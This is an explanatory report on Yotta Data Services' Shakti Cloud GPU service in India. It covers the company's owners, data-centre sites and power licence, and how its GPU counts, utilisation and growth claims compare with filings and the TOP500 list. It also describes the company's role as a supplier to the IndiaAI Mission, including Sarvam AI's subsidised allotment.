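# Shakti Cloud: Yotta's GPU cloud and its part in the IndiaAI Mission

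## What is Shakti Cloud, and who runs it?

Shakti Cloud is a computing service that rents out NVIDIA's AI chips from data centres in India. Yotta Data Services, a Mumbai company in the Hiranandani property group, runs the service and announced it in December 2023. Startups, companies, research labs and government-backed AI projects use it to build and run AI models.

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed them to draw images, which takes a huge number of small calculations at once, and AI models require much the same kind of calculation. A GPU cloud sells time on these chips by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. The price normally includes the server around the chip, electricity, cooling and the staff who replace broken parts.

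Renting GPUs can cost far less than buying them for a company that needs them only briefly. *Leading Vertically Integrated AI Infrastructure and High-Performance Compute Provider* (2025), an October 2025 investor presentation from Yotta's parent company, Nidar, lists a budget of $47,250 for each H100, the NVIDIA chip on which Yotta built the service, excluding networking and storage. Nidar expected to rent out each chip for about $1.60 to $1.75 an hour. As a rough comparison, a customer could rent an H100 around the clock at those prices for more than three years before the rent exceeded the purchase price, and a buyer would also have to pay for power and a building. A firm that needs 512 H100s for six weeks would pay about $900,000 in rent. Buying the chips alone would cost $24 million, and the firm would still own them after it had finished using them. Companies that can keep their chips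 busy for years often do buy.

### One job on Shakti Cloud

Yotta and NVIDIA both cite Sarvam AI, an Indian startup that builds language models for Indian languages, as an example customer. In May 2025, Yotta announced that Sarvam would train a model on Shakti Cloud as part of a government programme (Yotta, 2025). Neither Yotta nor NVIDIA has published a log of that job, but their descriptions of the equipment are detailed enough to trace how a similar job would run.

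Customers start using Shakti Cloud through a web portal. In a December 2023 interview that Yotta (2026) carries on its website, Sunil Gupta, the company's chief executive, said a startup opens an account, subscribes to some capacity, chooses tools and pre-trained models, and adds its own data. Yotta says customers with very large datasets can bring their disks to the data centre, and the GPU plans include data transfer in and out.

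The work then goes to servers that typically hold eight H100s each, so a 512-GPU job occupies 64 servers. Inside a server, the chips exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection. Between servers, they use InfiniBand, a type of network that came out of supercomputing. During training, each group of GPUs processes its own slice of the data, and all of them must combine their results before the next step can start, so one slow link can leave hundreds of expensive chips idle.

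Yotta's InfiniBand links run at 400 gigabits per second. Yotta also advertises "3200 GBps" between servers, which would mean 3,200 gigabytes per second. This is probably a typo for gigabits, since eight 400-gigabit links total 3,200 gigabits, or 400 gigabytes, per second.

During training, storage supplies the data and holds regular copies of the partly trained model, so that a crash sets the work back by hours rather than weeks. Yotta uses fast flash drives (NVMe) for this, with advertised speeds of 4 terabytes per second for reading and 2 for writing, and keeps bulk data on a separate set of solid-state disks.

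Yotta offers two standard software packages for scheduling work across machines, Slurm and Kubernetes. Slurm keeps a queue of jobs and assigns each one to idle servers, which suits long training runs. Kubernetes keeps packaged programs running and restarts them after a failure, which suits a trained model that has to answer users all day. In 2025 Yotta added NVIDIA's DGX Cloud Lepton, which monitors the health of the GPUs and helps trace faults.

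A job of this size needs whole servers, each of which Yotta rents to one customer at a time. A smaller team can rent a virtual machine, a software-defined computer, with either H100 GPUs or L40S GPUs, which also handle graphics. A company that only wants to use a model can pay for an endpoint, an address where its program sends text and gets an answer back from a model that Yotta runs. Customers pay by the hour or reserve capacity for longer. NVIDIA's *Yotta Built India’s First Sovereign AI Infrastructure With Shakti Cloud* adds that Yotta also accepts equity in place of cash.

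All this produces a lot of heat. Gupta put the load at 40 to 60 kilowatts per rack, with a seven- or eightfold rise in power and cooling density. Yotta cools the racks by running chilled water through heat exchangers in their rear doors. In 2023 Gupta hoped that liquid cooling would bring the ratio of total power to computing power below 1.1. Two years later Nidar was still planning for a ratio of 1.5, or half a watt of overhead for every watt that reaches a computer.

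### The owners and the sites

Yotta's parent is Nidar Infrastructure Limited, which described Yotta as a wholly owned subsidiary in an October 2025 investor presentation. Blackridge Research's *Tachyon9 Secures 15-Year, $2.34 Billion MOU with Nidar Infrastructure*, an article about a data-centre deal, instead calls Nidar the "majority shareholder", which would imply that someone else holds a stake. The presentation is better evidence of who owned Yotta at that date.

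Yotta's chairman is Darshan Hiranandani, who co-founded the company with Gupta. According to Yotta's *Building India’s Sovereign AI and Cloud Infrastructure for the World*, Hiranandani is also chief executive of the Hiranandani Group and founded the gas company H-Energy. In a November 2025 release, Yotta (2025) also identified him as a director of Nidar's largest shareholder, so the family has influence through ownership as well as the chairmanship. Gupta has built more than 20 data centres for other companies and held senior posts at NTT Netmagic for nine years, until 2019, when he and Hiranandani joined forces. Roughly speaking, the family brought land, construction and power, and Gupta knew how to run the buildings and whom to sell to.

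Besides Shakti Cloud, Nidar sells colocation, where customers install their own servers in its buildings, as well as general cloud and managed services, including a separate cloud called Yntraa.

The GPUs sit at two sites, NM1 in Panvel, near Mumbai, and D1 in Greater Noida, near Delhi. NM1 has a Tier IV rating, the Uptime Institute's highest, which Nidar equates with 99.995% availability, or about 26 minutes of downtime a year. D1 is Tier III, at 99.982%, or about an hour and a half. Yotta also has a second data centre on the Greater Noida campus, D2, and a smaller presence in GIFT City, Gujarat. It plans a 120-megawatt building in Delhi, called D4. In an interview for Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026), Gupta said he expected D4 to open between May and August 2027 and was still ordering the chips for it.

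Yotta has variously described its Navi Mumbai campus as 600 and 700 megawatts. Nidar told investors that the campus could support more than 320 megawatts of computing load, or about 480 megawatts with cooling and other overhead, based on Nidar's own ratio of 1.5. Yotta had 53 megawatts live across all its sites in October 2025.

### What the land and the power licence are worth

A data centre needs land and a large grid connection, and a developer can wait a long time for either. Nidar can get land from the Hiranandani land bank and a grid connection through a sister company that is a licensed electricity distributor.

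That company is Nidar Utilities Panvel LLP. Indian law treats the developer of a special economic zone as a licensed distributor of power inside the zone, and the Maharashtra Electricity Regulatory Commission (MERC) considered the company's claim to that status in *128 of 2016* (2017). MERC's *Statement of Reasons* (2017) explains the conditions attached to the licence. A later MERC case, *204 of 2020* (2021), concerned a request to add 169.72 hectares of the township next door.

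The group can buy electricity wholesale, bring it down from 110 kilovolts through its own substations and deliver it to the data centre, without asking the local utility for a connection or paying its tariff. Nidar claims that its customers at NM1 saved about 17% compared with buying from the incumbent distributor. It presented that figure as an illustrative example and did not show the calculation, so the figure deserves less weight than the licence.

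The utility was small when Yotta announced Shakti Cloud. Nidar Utilities Panvel LLP's *Submission of NUPLLP’s Q2 (July-23 to September-23) Quarterly energy accounting report* (2023) lists a single location, Hiranandani Fortune City, with a maximum demand of 5 megawatts. MERC's *Order in Case No. 6 of 2025* (2025) concerns the utility's request to buy another 3 megawatts from February 2025 to January 2029. Nidar's forecast for early 2026 allots 18.3 megawatts to about 11,000 GPUs. At that ratio, the 16,384 GPUs that Yotta first planned for NM1 would need about 27 megawatts, or perhaps less, since the forecast includes newer chips that draw more power. The group still has to obtain this electricity, even though the licence removes a middleman.

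This advantage is also local. Maharashtra's regulator issued the Panvel licence, so D1, which is in Greater Noida, Uttar Pradesh, does not benefit from it.

### The plan of December 2023

Yotta launched Shakti Cloud on 5 December 2023 and aimed to have 4,096 GPUs in operation by January 2024, 16,384 by June 2024 and 32,768 by the end of 2025 (Yotta, 2023). It planned to put the first 16,384 in NM1 and a cluster of similar size in D1. It had already placed what it called a large order for H100s with NVIDIA.

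Gupta said Yotta had only about 700 GPUs that month, and film and game studios had been the main users. He also said NVIDIA had told Yotta that the finished system might rank among the world's ten largest supercomputers. Deployment fell behind schedule. In October 2025 Nidar reported 8,192 H100s in operation, half the number due sixteen months earlier.

It was never quite clear which chips would make up the 16,384. The launch announcement mentioned only H100s. In an interview published two days earlier, Gupta called the order "a mixed bag" of H100s and L40S chips, but he contradicted himself by saying that about 1,000 of the 1,600 ordered were L40S and that H100s were the majority. Yotta's product page lists 16,384 H100s plus thousands of L40S chips.

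Yotta also advertised "16 exaflops" of AI computing power. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and a petaflop is a thousandth of that. An H100 can do about one petaflop in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training, which works with short, rounded numbers. So:

16,384 chips × about 1 petaflop each ≈ 16,000 petaflops = 16 exaflops

The figure is therefore calculated from the planned number of chips, not measured on a running machine. The same calculation for 8,192 H100s gives 8 exaflops. The figure is also a theoretical peak, and real training jobs often get less than half of that. It can't be compared with the usual supercomputer rankings, which use 64-bit arithmetic. At that precision, an H100 peaks at about 67 teraflops, so the full 16,384 would peak at around 1.1 exaflops.

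The launch also had NVIDIA's endorsement. Yotta became the first Indian member of NVIDIA's cloud partner programme, at the "Elite" level. By May 2025 it was also one of five "Reference Platform" partners worldwide, which build their clouds to NVIDIA's own blueprint, and the first company in the Asia-Pacific region to join Exemplar Clouds, an NVIDIA scheme for clouds that meet its performance benchmarks. By October 2025 Nidar counted six Reference Platform partners. Yotta tells investors that the partnership is "exclusive", which is an exaggeration because five other companies have the same status. The status probably helps Yotta with technical support and early access to new designs, but it doesn't protect it from shortages. Nidar warned investors of waits of more than 52 weeks for NVIDIA's chips.

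### The IndiaAI Mission and the word "sovereign"

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's AI programme. Among other things, it subsidises GPU rental from private clouds for startups and researchers, so the state does not have to build all the computing capacity itself. Yotta is an empanelled supplier, meaning the government has approved it to sell at agreed prices but has not promised it any orders. In May 2025, Yotta claimed to provide over half of the Mission's advanced GPU capacity. The Sarvam model, which Yotta and NVIDIA both call India's "sovereign" language model, is part of the programme.

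Yotta also calls the cloud "sovereign". It came closest to defining the term in its May 2025 announcement, where it said that the data stays within India's borders and under India's jurisdiction. Gupta's phrase "sovereign cloud operator" adds that the company in charge is Indian. This differs from renting in Mumbai from Amazon or Microsoft, because a US court can order an American company to hand over data it stores abroad, which might reasonably concern a hospital or a ministry.

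Yotta describes Shakti Cloud as "indigenously developed". It built the data centres and invested in its own management software, but the GPUs, the InfiniBand switches, much of the AI software and the Lepton system that monitors the GPUs come from NVIDIA. Yotta tells investors that its platform ends dependence on foreign cloud giants, but it has also linked the service to Microsoft's Azure AI products.

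American law also constrains Yotta. The US government decides which countries may buy NVIDIA's best chips and on what terms, and Nidar, which was then seeking a Nasdaq listing, named export controls among the laws Yotta must follow. If Washington tightened those rules against India, the GPUs already in Panvel and Greater Noida would presumably keep working and keep their data. But Yotta could have trouble getting software updates and spare parts, and it could not count on getting the 50,000 Vera Rubin chips that Gupta wants for D4.

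## How many GPUs are running, and how fully are they used?

The latest firm count of Shakti Cloud's GPUs is from February 2026, when Yotta (2026) reported "over 10,000" in production. The first batch, of just over 4,000 H100s, reached Panvel on 14 March 2024 (Yotta, 2024). The fleet therefore grew to about two and a half times its initial size in two years, although the original plan was to quadruple it in five months.

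The number of these chips in paid use is harder to establish. The clearest figure comes from a filing that Nidar made with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in December 2024. According to Construction World's *Yotta Data Files for $463M Nasdaq IPO*, Yotta had installed 4,096 H100s and customers were renting 1,752 of them, a utilisation of 43%. This figure counts every rented chip, including any that customers leave idle.

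| Date | Planned total, and when it was due | Installed | In paid use | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 4,096 (January 2024) | Just over 4,000 delivered, not yet running | None yet | Yotta |
| December 2024 | 16,384 (June 2024) | 4,096 | 1,752 | Construction World |
| April–June 2025 | About 32,000 (March 2025) | 5,336 | Not stated | Nidar |
| October 2025 | 32,768 (end of 2025) | 8,192 | 8,192, according to Nidar | Nidar |
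| February 2026 | 34,816 (March 2026) | Over 10,000 | Not stated | Yotta |
| August 2026 | About 39,000 (August 2026) | No new count | Not stated | None |

### Were the first 4,096 ever full?

In April 2024, Gupta said that enterprises had already booked the whole first batch of chips, which would go live by 15 May (Mishra, *Data centre operator Yotta plans capacity booster for AI efforts*). The filing, made months later, showed that more than half of those chips had no customer. Either the bookings were not firm or the customers went elsewhere.

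The 43% may also be older than the filing. Construction World dates the filing to 30 December 2024, but reports that Yotta expected 8,192 GPUs "by year-end" and planned a further order in 2024. Those plans make little sense with two days of the year left. Nidar probably carried the passage over from the first version it filed on 13 November, or from an earlier draft.

Revenue offers a rough check. Nidar reported about $18 million from AI services in the year to March 2025. If the 4,096 GPUs went live on 15 May 2024, as Gupta had promised, they were available for 321 days of that year:

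4,096 GPUs × 321 days × 24 hours ≈ 31.6 million GPU-hours

31.6 million GPU-hours × $1.75 ≈ $55 million

Actual revenue was therefore about a third of what a full cluster would have earned at $1.75 an hour. At the $2 to $2.50 Gupta was quoting in April 2024, the share falls to roughly a quarter. The estimate would be higher if the cluster started late, and lower if some of the revenue came from other chips or from software. Most of the cluster probably earned nothing for most of its first year.

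The reported figures were much better by October 2025. Nidar said that all 8,192 H100s were "operating and generating revenue", with orders worth about $121 million a year. It estimated that renting out whole servers could earn at most $10.4 million a month, or about $125 million a year, so the orders would fill 97% of the fleet. That percentage is best treated as an upper limit, because Nidar's definition of recurring revenue includes orders on which customers have yet to start paying and assumes that customers will renew their contracts. Most of the H100 contracts ran for a year or less.

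The next 2,000 or so chips were probably H200s. Nidar had a private customer's order for 2,048 of them, due for delivery by December 2025. Adding these to the 8,192 gives 10,240, which fits "over 10,000". Motilal Oswal's *Yotta plots $4 billion IPO with latest funding round* (2026) instead described a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which is probably a simplification.

### The forecast of 34,816

In October 2025 Nidar showed investors a chart on which the fleet rose from 8,192 GPUs to 34,816 by March 2026. The total combined chips of very different status:

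8,192 H100s + 2,048 H200s + 8,192 B200s = 18,432

18,432 + 16,384 more B200s under a revenue-sharing plan = 34,816

Only the 8,192 H100s were running at the time. Nidar expected 3,072 of the B200s that Yotta was to deploy itself to be earning money by March, with the other 5,120 still being installed. The 16,384 GPUs in the revenue-sharing plan depended on an outside investor, and Nidar left them out of its main financial projections.

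Those projections were far lower. Nidar assumed about 11,000 GPUs would be in operation in the first three months of 2026, close to the 10,000 or so that Yotta reported. The chart showed more than three times as many as Yotta reported. An investor who read only the chart would have formed a very different idea of the business from one who also read the assumptions at the back of the same document.

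The chart's last bar, 84,816 GPUs by September 2026, was even less reliable. It included 50,000 GPUs that Yotta would have the "capacity to install" within 12 to 18 months, but even 12 months from October 2025 is after September 2026. Capacity to install also means a building with power and cooling, which Yotta could have without owning the chips.

### Who said 16,000?

Yotta does not seem to have reached 16,000 H100s, though the figure has circulated for a long time. NVIDIA's *Yotta CEO Sunil Gupta on Supercharging India's Fast-Growing AI Market*, a podcast page from around the time of NVIDIA's spring 2024 conference, describes Shakti Cloud as already having "over 16,000" H100s. Yotta had only just received its first 4,000.

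SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests and ranks GPU clouds, repeated the number in its ClusterMAX ranking. In the entry *Yotta*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel wrote that the company "has announced" over 16,000 deployed H100s, and that it would have the most GPUs in India with 32,768 by the end of 2025. They measured neither figure. They put Yotta in the "Unavailable" category, for services they could not yet verify, and mentioned difficulties in testing the cloud. The entry is evidence of what Yotta had announced and should not count as a second source for the number.

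Gupta himself later gave a smaller figure. In 2024 he told Mishra that Yotta had invested around $1 billion to buy 16,000 H100s and the infrastructure around them. Singh's early 2026 interview, *We will multiply India’s compute capacity 25–30 times*, quotes him describing a "large order of 8,000 GPUs", worth $500 million. Both work out to about $62,500 per GPU, so this looks like the same project at half the size.

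### What the TOP500 entry proves

The best outside check is TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by how fast they solve a very large set of equations. TOP500's *Shakti Cloud, Yotta Data Services Private Limited* lists a Mumbai system with 294,336 cores, built in 2025 from Dell servers with H100s. It does not list the number of GPUs, but the core count gives it away. Each server has two 56-core processors and eight H100s, and TOP500 counts each of the 132 computing units inside an H100 as a core:

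(2 × 56) + (8 × 132) = 1,168 cores per server

294,336 ÷ 1,168 = 252 servers

252 × 8 = 2,016 H100s

The division leaves no remainder, which suggests the GPU count is right. The entry's theoretical peak of 102.816 petaflops also fits, since it works out to exactly 51 teraflops for each of 2,016 GPUs. That is below the H100's usual 64-bit peak of 67 teraflops, probably because Yotta calculated the peak at a lower clock speed.

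The system reached 84.3 petaflops on the benchmark, or 82% of that peak. So at least 2,016 H100s were connected and working as one machine, which is better evidence than a press release. Yotta may have had more. An owner chooses which system to enter, and a benchmark run ties up every server in it, so Yotta would have had good reason to leave out servers that customers were renting. Nidar's count of 8,192 in October 2025 is about four times as high, but it is compatible with this minimum.

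The system ranked 28th in November 2025 and 32nd in June 2026. In March 2024, Yotta called Shakti Cloud "the world's 10th fastest supercomputer", five days after the first chips arrived and about two months before they were due to go live. Yotta can only have meant the planned machine. At the speed per chip that Yotta later achieved, 16,384 H100s would score about 685 petaflops, eight times the actual result, if linking so many more servers caused no loss of speed.

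### The Blackwell cluster

Yotta's next major expansion is a cluster of 20,736 B300 GPUs, which it announced in February 2026 and expected to have running by August. It plans to house them in about 2,600 liquid-cooled servers at D2 in Greater Noida, with extra capacity in Navi Mumbai. InfiniBand links would connect them at 800 gigabits per second, twice the speed of the links in the H100 cluster, and Yotta specified more than 40 petabytes of fast shared storage.

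Yotta promised nearly all of these chips to two users before it had any of them. NVIDIA is to take roughly half under a four-year deal for DGX Cloud, its service for renting out AI computing. Yotta committed more than 10,000 more to the IndiaAI Mission. If NVIDIA's half is 10,368, fewer than 400 remain for anyone else.

The completion date soon slipped. Gorilla Technology, a London-based company that supplies the hardware, announced its part in the project in April, and Rediff's *Gorilla Technology Boosts AI Infrastructure Collaboration With Yotta* (2026) gave the new date as 30 September. On 2 June, less than three months before Yotta's original date, Gorilla Technology (2026) announced a deal of about $2 billion with the server maker Supermicro for the 20,736 B300s, 5,120 B200s and their networking. On 8 September, three weeks before the revised date, Gorilla Technology (2026) announced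 that the Yotta programme was moving "into Physical Execution", which suggests that the cluster was not close to completion.

Gorilla's accounts support this. Gorilla Technology (2026) reported in November that the whole company spent about $218 million in cash on property and equipment from July to September, which would cover only about a tenth of the Supermicro deal even if all of it went to Yotta's project. Cash spending is an imperfect guide, since a supplier can deliver on credit or a lender can pay the supplier directly. Still, the full cluster was very probably not running by the end of September, and as of early December 2026 neither Yotta nor Gorilla appears to have confirmed that it is running.

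The 5,120 B200s are late as well. Business Today (2026) reported that Gorilla had agreed in March 2026 to supply Yotta with more than 5,000 GPUs, which Yotta would run at NM1. The order was for about 640 servers, which makes 5,120 GPUs at eight per server. Nidar's October forecast had the same number of B200s under installation by March. If these are the same chips, which seems likely, Yotta was still signing for them in March, when it was meant to be installing them. In April, Gorilla expected deliveries to run until the end of July.

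### Why the fleet fell behind

A chip shortage explains little about Yotta's first year, although NVIDIA's waiting times were long and Gupta did speak of a global shortage in 2024. Yotta couldn't rent out most of the chips it had that year. With 2,300 H100s idle, it had little reason to buy another 12,000, however quickly they could be delivered.

Weak demand fits that period much better. Nidar admitted to investors that AI services had performed below its original projections. Gupta had told Mishra that the Indian market was at an early stage, that startups and research labs would be the main customers for the next year or so, and that consultants would have to show ordinary companies what to do with AI. The price also fell. Gupta quoted $2 to $2.50 an hour at the time, compared with about $1.60 to $1.75 in Nidar's 2025 contracts and forecasts.

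Government demand accounted for most of the change in 2025. Between April and September, the IndiaAI Mission awarded Yotta a contract for 5,832 H100s. That leaves 2,360 of the 8,192 on order for all other customers, not many more than the 1,752 in use at the time of the 2024 filing. So the doubling of the H100 fleet doesn't show that private demand had doubled.

Financing probably mattered throughout, but it is hard to separate from demand because lenders want to see customers. The 8,192 H100s by which Yotta fell short of its original plan would have cost about $387 million at Nidar's budget price, before networking and storage. Nidar had a record of losses and warned investors that its growth depended on outside capital. Given what happened with the first 4,096 GPUs, it was sensible that by August 2026 Yotta was increasingly buying against signed contracts instead of expected demand, as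 Kotak Neo's *Yotta Data Services IPO* (2026) reports.

For the Blackwell chips, delivery seems to be a tighter limit than demand. Yotta had buyers lined up for nearly all the B300s, so weak demand can't explain that delay. In August 2026, Outlook Business reported that Hiranandani said demand was very strong and the focus had moved to building and getting equipment on time. Even so, Yotta was preparing to order another 95,000 GPUs that month.

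### Who uses the capacity

Kotak Neo reported in August 2026 that about 80% of Yotta's GPU capacity was serving customers in the United States and Europe. Outlook Business reported the same month that clients who pay in dollars had brought in about 20% of revenue in the previous year, and that Hiranandani expected their share to reach 80% in the next year.

Part of the gap arises because the 80% refers to GPUs, while the 20% refers to all of Yotta's revenue, including data-centre space and ordinary cloud services that it sells mostly in rupees. Nidar forecast that AI services would bring in $121 million out of $206 million, or 59%, in the year to March 2026. If every dollar client was renting GPUs, 20% of total revenue would be about a third of GPU revenue. That is still well below 80%, so if both reports are right, foreign use must have grown quickly in 2026.

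NVIDIA had been using Yotta's GPUs for DGX Cloud for about a year by February 2026, and a single customer of that size could have changed the mix of domestic and foreign customers. Foreign customers were already showing interest in April 2024, when Gupta said that most of his potential sales came from Europe, the Asia-Pacific region and West Asia.

The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the government contract, though. If Yotta still had about 10,000 GPUs in August 2026, only around 2,000 would have been left for India, but the IndiaAI Mission had contracted for 5,832 H100s alone. For those to fit into the remaining 20%, Yotta would need more than 29,000 GPUs. Perhaps the Mission was using far fewer chips than it had contracted for, or the 80% included chips that foreign customers had reserved but Yotta had not yet installed. Kotak Neo's figure may also be a garbled version of Hiranandani's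 forecast, since both are 80% and appeared in the same month. Yotta has not published a breakdown, so the figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

### Is it India's largest?

Motilal Oswal described Yotta's 10,000 chips as India's largest cluster of NVIDIA AI processors. Gupta claimed in the interview with Singh that Yotta owned and operated more than 75% of the country's GPU capacity.

With 10,000 GPUs at Yotta, Gupta's 75% figure would imply a national total of at most about 13,300. IT Brief India cited 38,000 GPUs for the IndiaAI Mission alone, of which Yotta had committed 9,216, or 24%. The 38,000 may well include chips that suppliers have promised but not installed, so it doesn't by itself disprove Gupta's claim. But the claim would hold only if no more than about a third of those GPUs were running and India had none outside the mission. The total also depends on whether it includes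 the GPUs that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run in their Indian data centres.

Gupta's prediction that the new chips would multiply India's computing capacity 25 to 30 times is less well supported. He expected to add about 31,000 GPUs to Yotta's 10,000, which would roughly quadruple its fleet. The new chips are faster, but they would have to be around eight times as fast as the existing ones to make up the difference.

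Most of the available figures for Yotta's rivals are for orders. AMI Intelligence, part of the Greenko energy group, has placed a binding order for 9,000 Vera Rubin GPUs for a site in Hyderabad, according to Business Standard. The engineering company Larsen & Toubro (L&T) announced in August 2026 that it would install 10,000 B300s in Chennai for the American firm Together AI, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Индия строит гигантский кластер из 10 000 Nvidia B300*. L&T gave no start date, though some of the site's power equipment was ready. The cloud company E2E Networks, in which L&T bought a 21% stake, already rents space in an L&T data centre for its own Blackwell cluster.

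Yotta may well have had the most GPUs of any Indian company in early 2026, since none of these orders has produced a larger working fleet. But if L&T switches on its 10,000 B300s before Yotta finishes its own cluster, Yotta could have as many chips as L&T and much less computing power, because most of Yotta's confirmed GPUs are still H100s.

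## What does Yotta supply to the IndiaAI Mission, and who gets it?

Yotta mainly supplies the IndiaAI Mission with time on H100 GPUs. Most of that time seems to have gone to Sarvam AI and Soket AI Labs, two startups that build language models. By October 2025 Yotta had contracts to provide the Mission with 5,832 H100s. It has also promised more than 18,000 newer GPUs, but it does not appear to have confirmed that any are running for the Mission yet.

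### How the government buys GPU time

India's cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this is about $1.2 billion at ₹85.5 to the dollar, the rate Yotta used in its October 2025 investor presentation. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that it was aiming for at least 10,000 GPUs.

On 16 August 2024, the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) invited cloud companies to apply for empanelment, and 19 applied (MeitY, 2025). The ministry asked 13 to present their plans to a technical committee, then opened the price bids of the 10 that passed.

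Officials call the lowest bid for a GPU-hour "L1". By March 2025, according to a later reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), suppliers were offering 14,517 GPUs at L1 rates, which averaged ₹115 an hour. Companies that had bid more must therefore have lowered their prices to match the lowest bid. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) gives the L1 price of an H100 as around ₹140 ($1.64) an hour. Suppliers had six months from their letters of intent, dated 7 February 2025, to install the chips.

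Startups, universities, small firms and public bodies apply for GPU time on the Mission's portal. IndiaAI, the ministry's division for the programme, asks each applicant for a technical plan, the expected impact and an estimated cost. It automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours. A committee reviews larger requests. Applicants must submit these between the 1st and the 25th of the month, and the committee publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next month.

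The 5,000 GPU-hour limit would run an eight-H100 server for 26 days and, at ₹140 per GPU-hour, cost ₹700,000. With the standard 40% subsidy, the state would pay ₹280,000 and the user ₹420,000, so the supplier depends on both to pay for each job. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* describes the subsidy as a coupon scheme.

Sources disagree about the size of the subsidy for companies that build foundation models (large, general-purpose models that others can adapt). Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reports that an unnamed source told the news site Moneycontrol that the state covers 100% of their computing costs. An explainer from PIB, the government's press office, puts the subsidy at "up to 25%". The recorded subsidy for Sarvam, one of these companies, was 40%.

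### Who pays for idle chips

When Yotta joined the Mission in February 2025, Gupta said the government had left the investment risk to suppliers and was giving money to users instead (Yotta, 2025). Rather than buying its own GPUs, which would soon become outdated, the government pays only for the GPU hours it has approved.

If nobody rents an H100 for a year, its supplier loses about $14,000 in revenue at the Mission's price, while the government pays nothing. Suppliers can limit that risk by waiting for orders before buying GPUs, which E2E Networks, a rival supplier, accused others of doing. In Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*, E2E said it was the only company to make all its promised GPUs available on the first day. But it had promised only 1,256, which is much easier to provide than Yotta's 9,216.

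The government has started to take back some of the risk. An official told Business Standard in October 2026 that in the latest bidding round, for 10,000 GPUs, the state would buy five years of GPU time from the winners and then hand it out to applicants. That could be expensive:

10,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × ₹115 ≈ ₹10.1 billion a year

The Mission's total budget for 2026–27 is ₹10 billion, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). Users' payments would cover part of the cost, and the state might get a bulk discount. But newer chips usually cost more than ₹115 an hour, and taxpayers would pay for any unused hours.

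### Yotta's promises and contracts

In February 2025 Yotta committed 9,216 GPUs to the Mission: 8,192 H100s and 1,024 L40S chips. It advertised "instant access" but also said the GPUs would arrive in phases. At the time, it had installed only about half as many H100s as it had promised.

Yotta (2025) told investors that between April and September it had won three-year contracts with the Mission for 5,832 H100s at about $1.60 per GPU-hour and 8,192 B200s at $3.30. The H100 price is about ₹137, almost exactly the lowest bid (L1). The contracts cover 71% of the H100s Yotta had earlier committed.

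How firm the three-year term is remains unclear. Most of Yotta's H100 contracts were much shorter, and Sarvam's allotment seems to have covered about six months. The term may be how long the Mission can place orders at the agreed price, in which case Yotta would still need a steady supply of approved users.

Most of the B200s were late. In February 2026, Yotta promised the Mission more than 10,000 B300s from its planned Blackwell cluster, but it gave no price or contract length and did not say whether they would replace the B200s or add to them.

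### Does Yotta provide more than half?

Yotta has claimed since February 2025 that it provides over 50% of the Mission's advanced GPU capacity. Whether that is true depends on the date and what is counted.

| Date | Programme total | Yotta's GPUs | Yotta's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 18,693 approved in the first round | 9,216 promised | 49% |
| March 2025 | 14,517 offered at L1 prices | 9,216 promised | 63%, if all were offered at L1 |
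| June 2025 | About 17,300 installed | About 5,336 installed for all customers | At most 31% |
| Mid-2025 | 34,333 approved after two rounds | 9,216 promised | 27% |
| October 2025 | 34,333, the same total | 17,408 promised, including the B200s | 51%, if the total includes the B200s |
| 2026 | More than 38,000 "onboarded" | 17,408 promised, excluding the B300s | At most 46% |

The claim was reasonable for the first round, since Yotta's 8,192 H100s were 64% of the 12,896 that the government had approved, and "advanced" can fairly exclude weaker chips. But it was wrong about the GPUs actually installed. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reports a total of about 17,300 in June 2025. Even if Yotta had reserved every chip it owned for the Mission, it would have supplied less than a third of them.

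After the second round, Yotta's share of the mission's GPUs fell below half unless the count included B200s it had yet to install. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* gives the latest official total as more than 38,000 GPUs. In July 2026, Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026) also cited about 62,000 for the wider programme. Even if Yotta added its 10,000 B300s to everything else it had promised, it would have about 44% of the 62,000.

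### Sarvam AI

Sarvam received 4,096 H100s from Yotta, by far the largest allotment of the programme's first months. According to IndiaAI's data, the total cost was ₹246.71 crore (about $29 million), of which the state subsidised ₹98.68 crore ($11.5 million).

The reports of the allotment leave out its length, but the price gives a good idea:

₹2,467.1 million ÷ (4,096 GPUs × ₹140) ≈ 4,300 hours, or about 180 days

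Sarvam probably got the chips for six months. It may have got more time later, since some model builders have had more than one approval.

The subsidy is exactly 40% of the cost, and Sarvam may have paid the remaining ₹148 crore or so itself. However, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported in June 2026 that Sarvam had issued debentures, a form of debt that must convert into shares, to the government in return for subsidised computing. Officials expected them to become 1–2% of a company worth about $1.5 billion, or $15–30 million. The remaining ₹148 crore falls within that range, at roughly $15–17 million depending on the exchange rate. This is a guess, but the government may instead have covered the whole cost, partly as a subsidy and partly as an investment, which would also explain the reports of 100% support.

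In a testimonial that Yotta (2026) published in March, Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said Sarvam had trained all its models on Shakti Cloud's H100s and was building a large language model on the 4,096 chips. He also said Shakti Cloud handled over a million requests a day for Sarvam, so Sarvam uses it to run models as well as to train them. The testimonial is marketing, but IndiaAI's own data confirm the supplier and the number of chips. Dhruvaraj (2026) describes Sarvam's models, which include Sarvam 105B, as trained from scratch in India rather than adapted from a foreign model.

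In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that sells access to its own AI model and to models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reports that critics objected because Sarvam was a leading advocate of Indian independence in AI.

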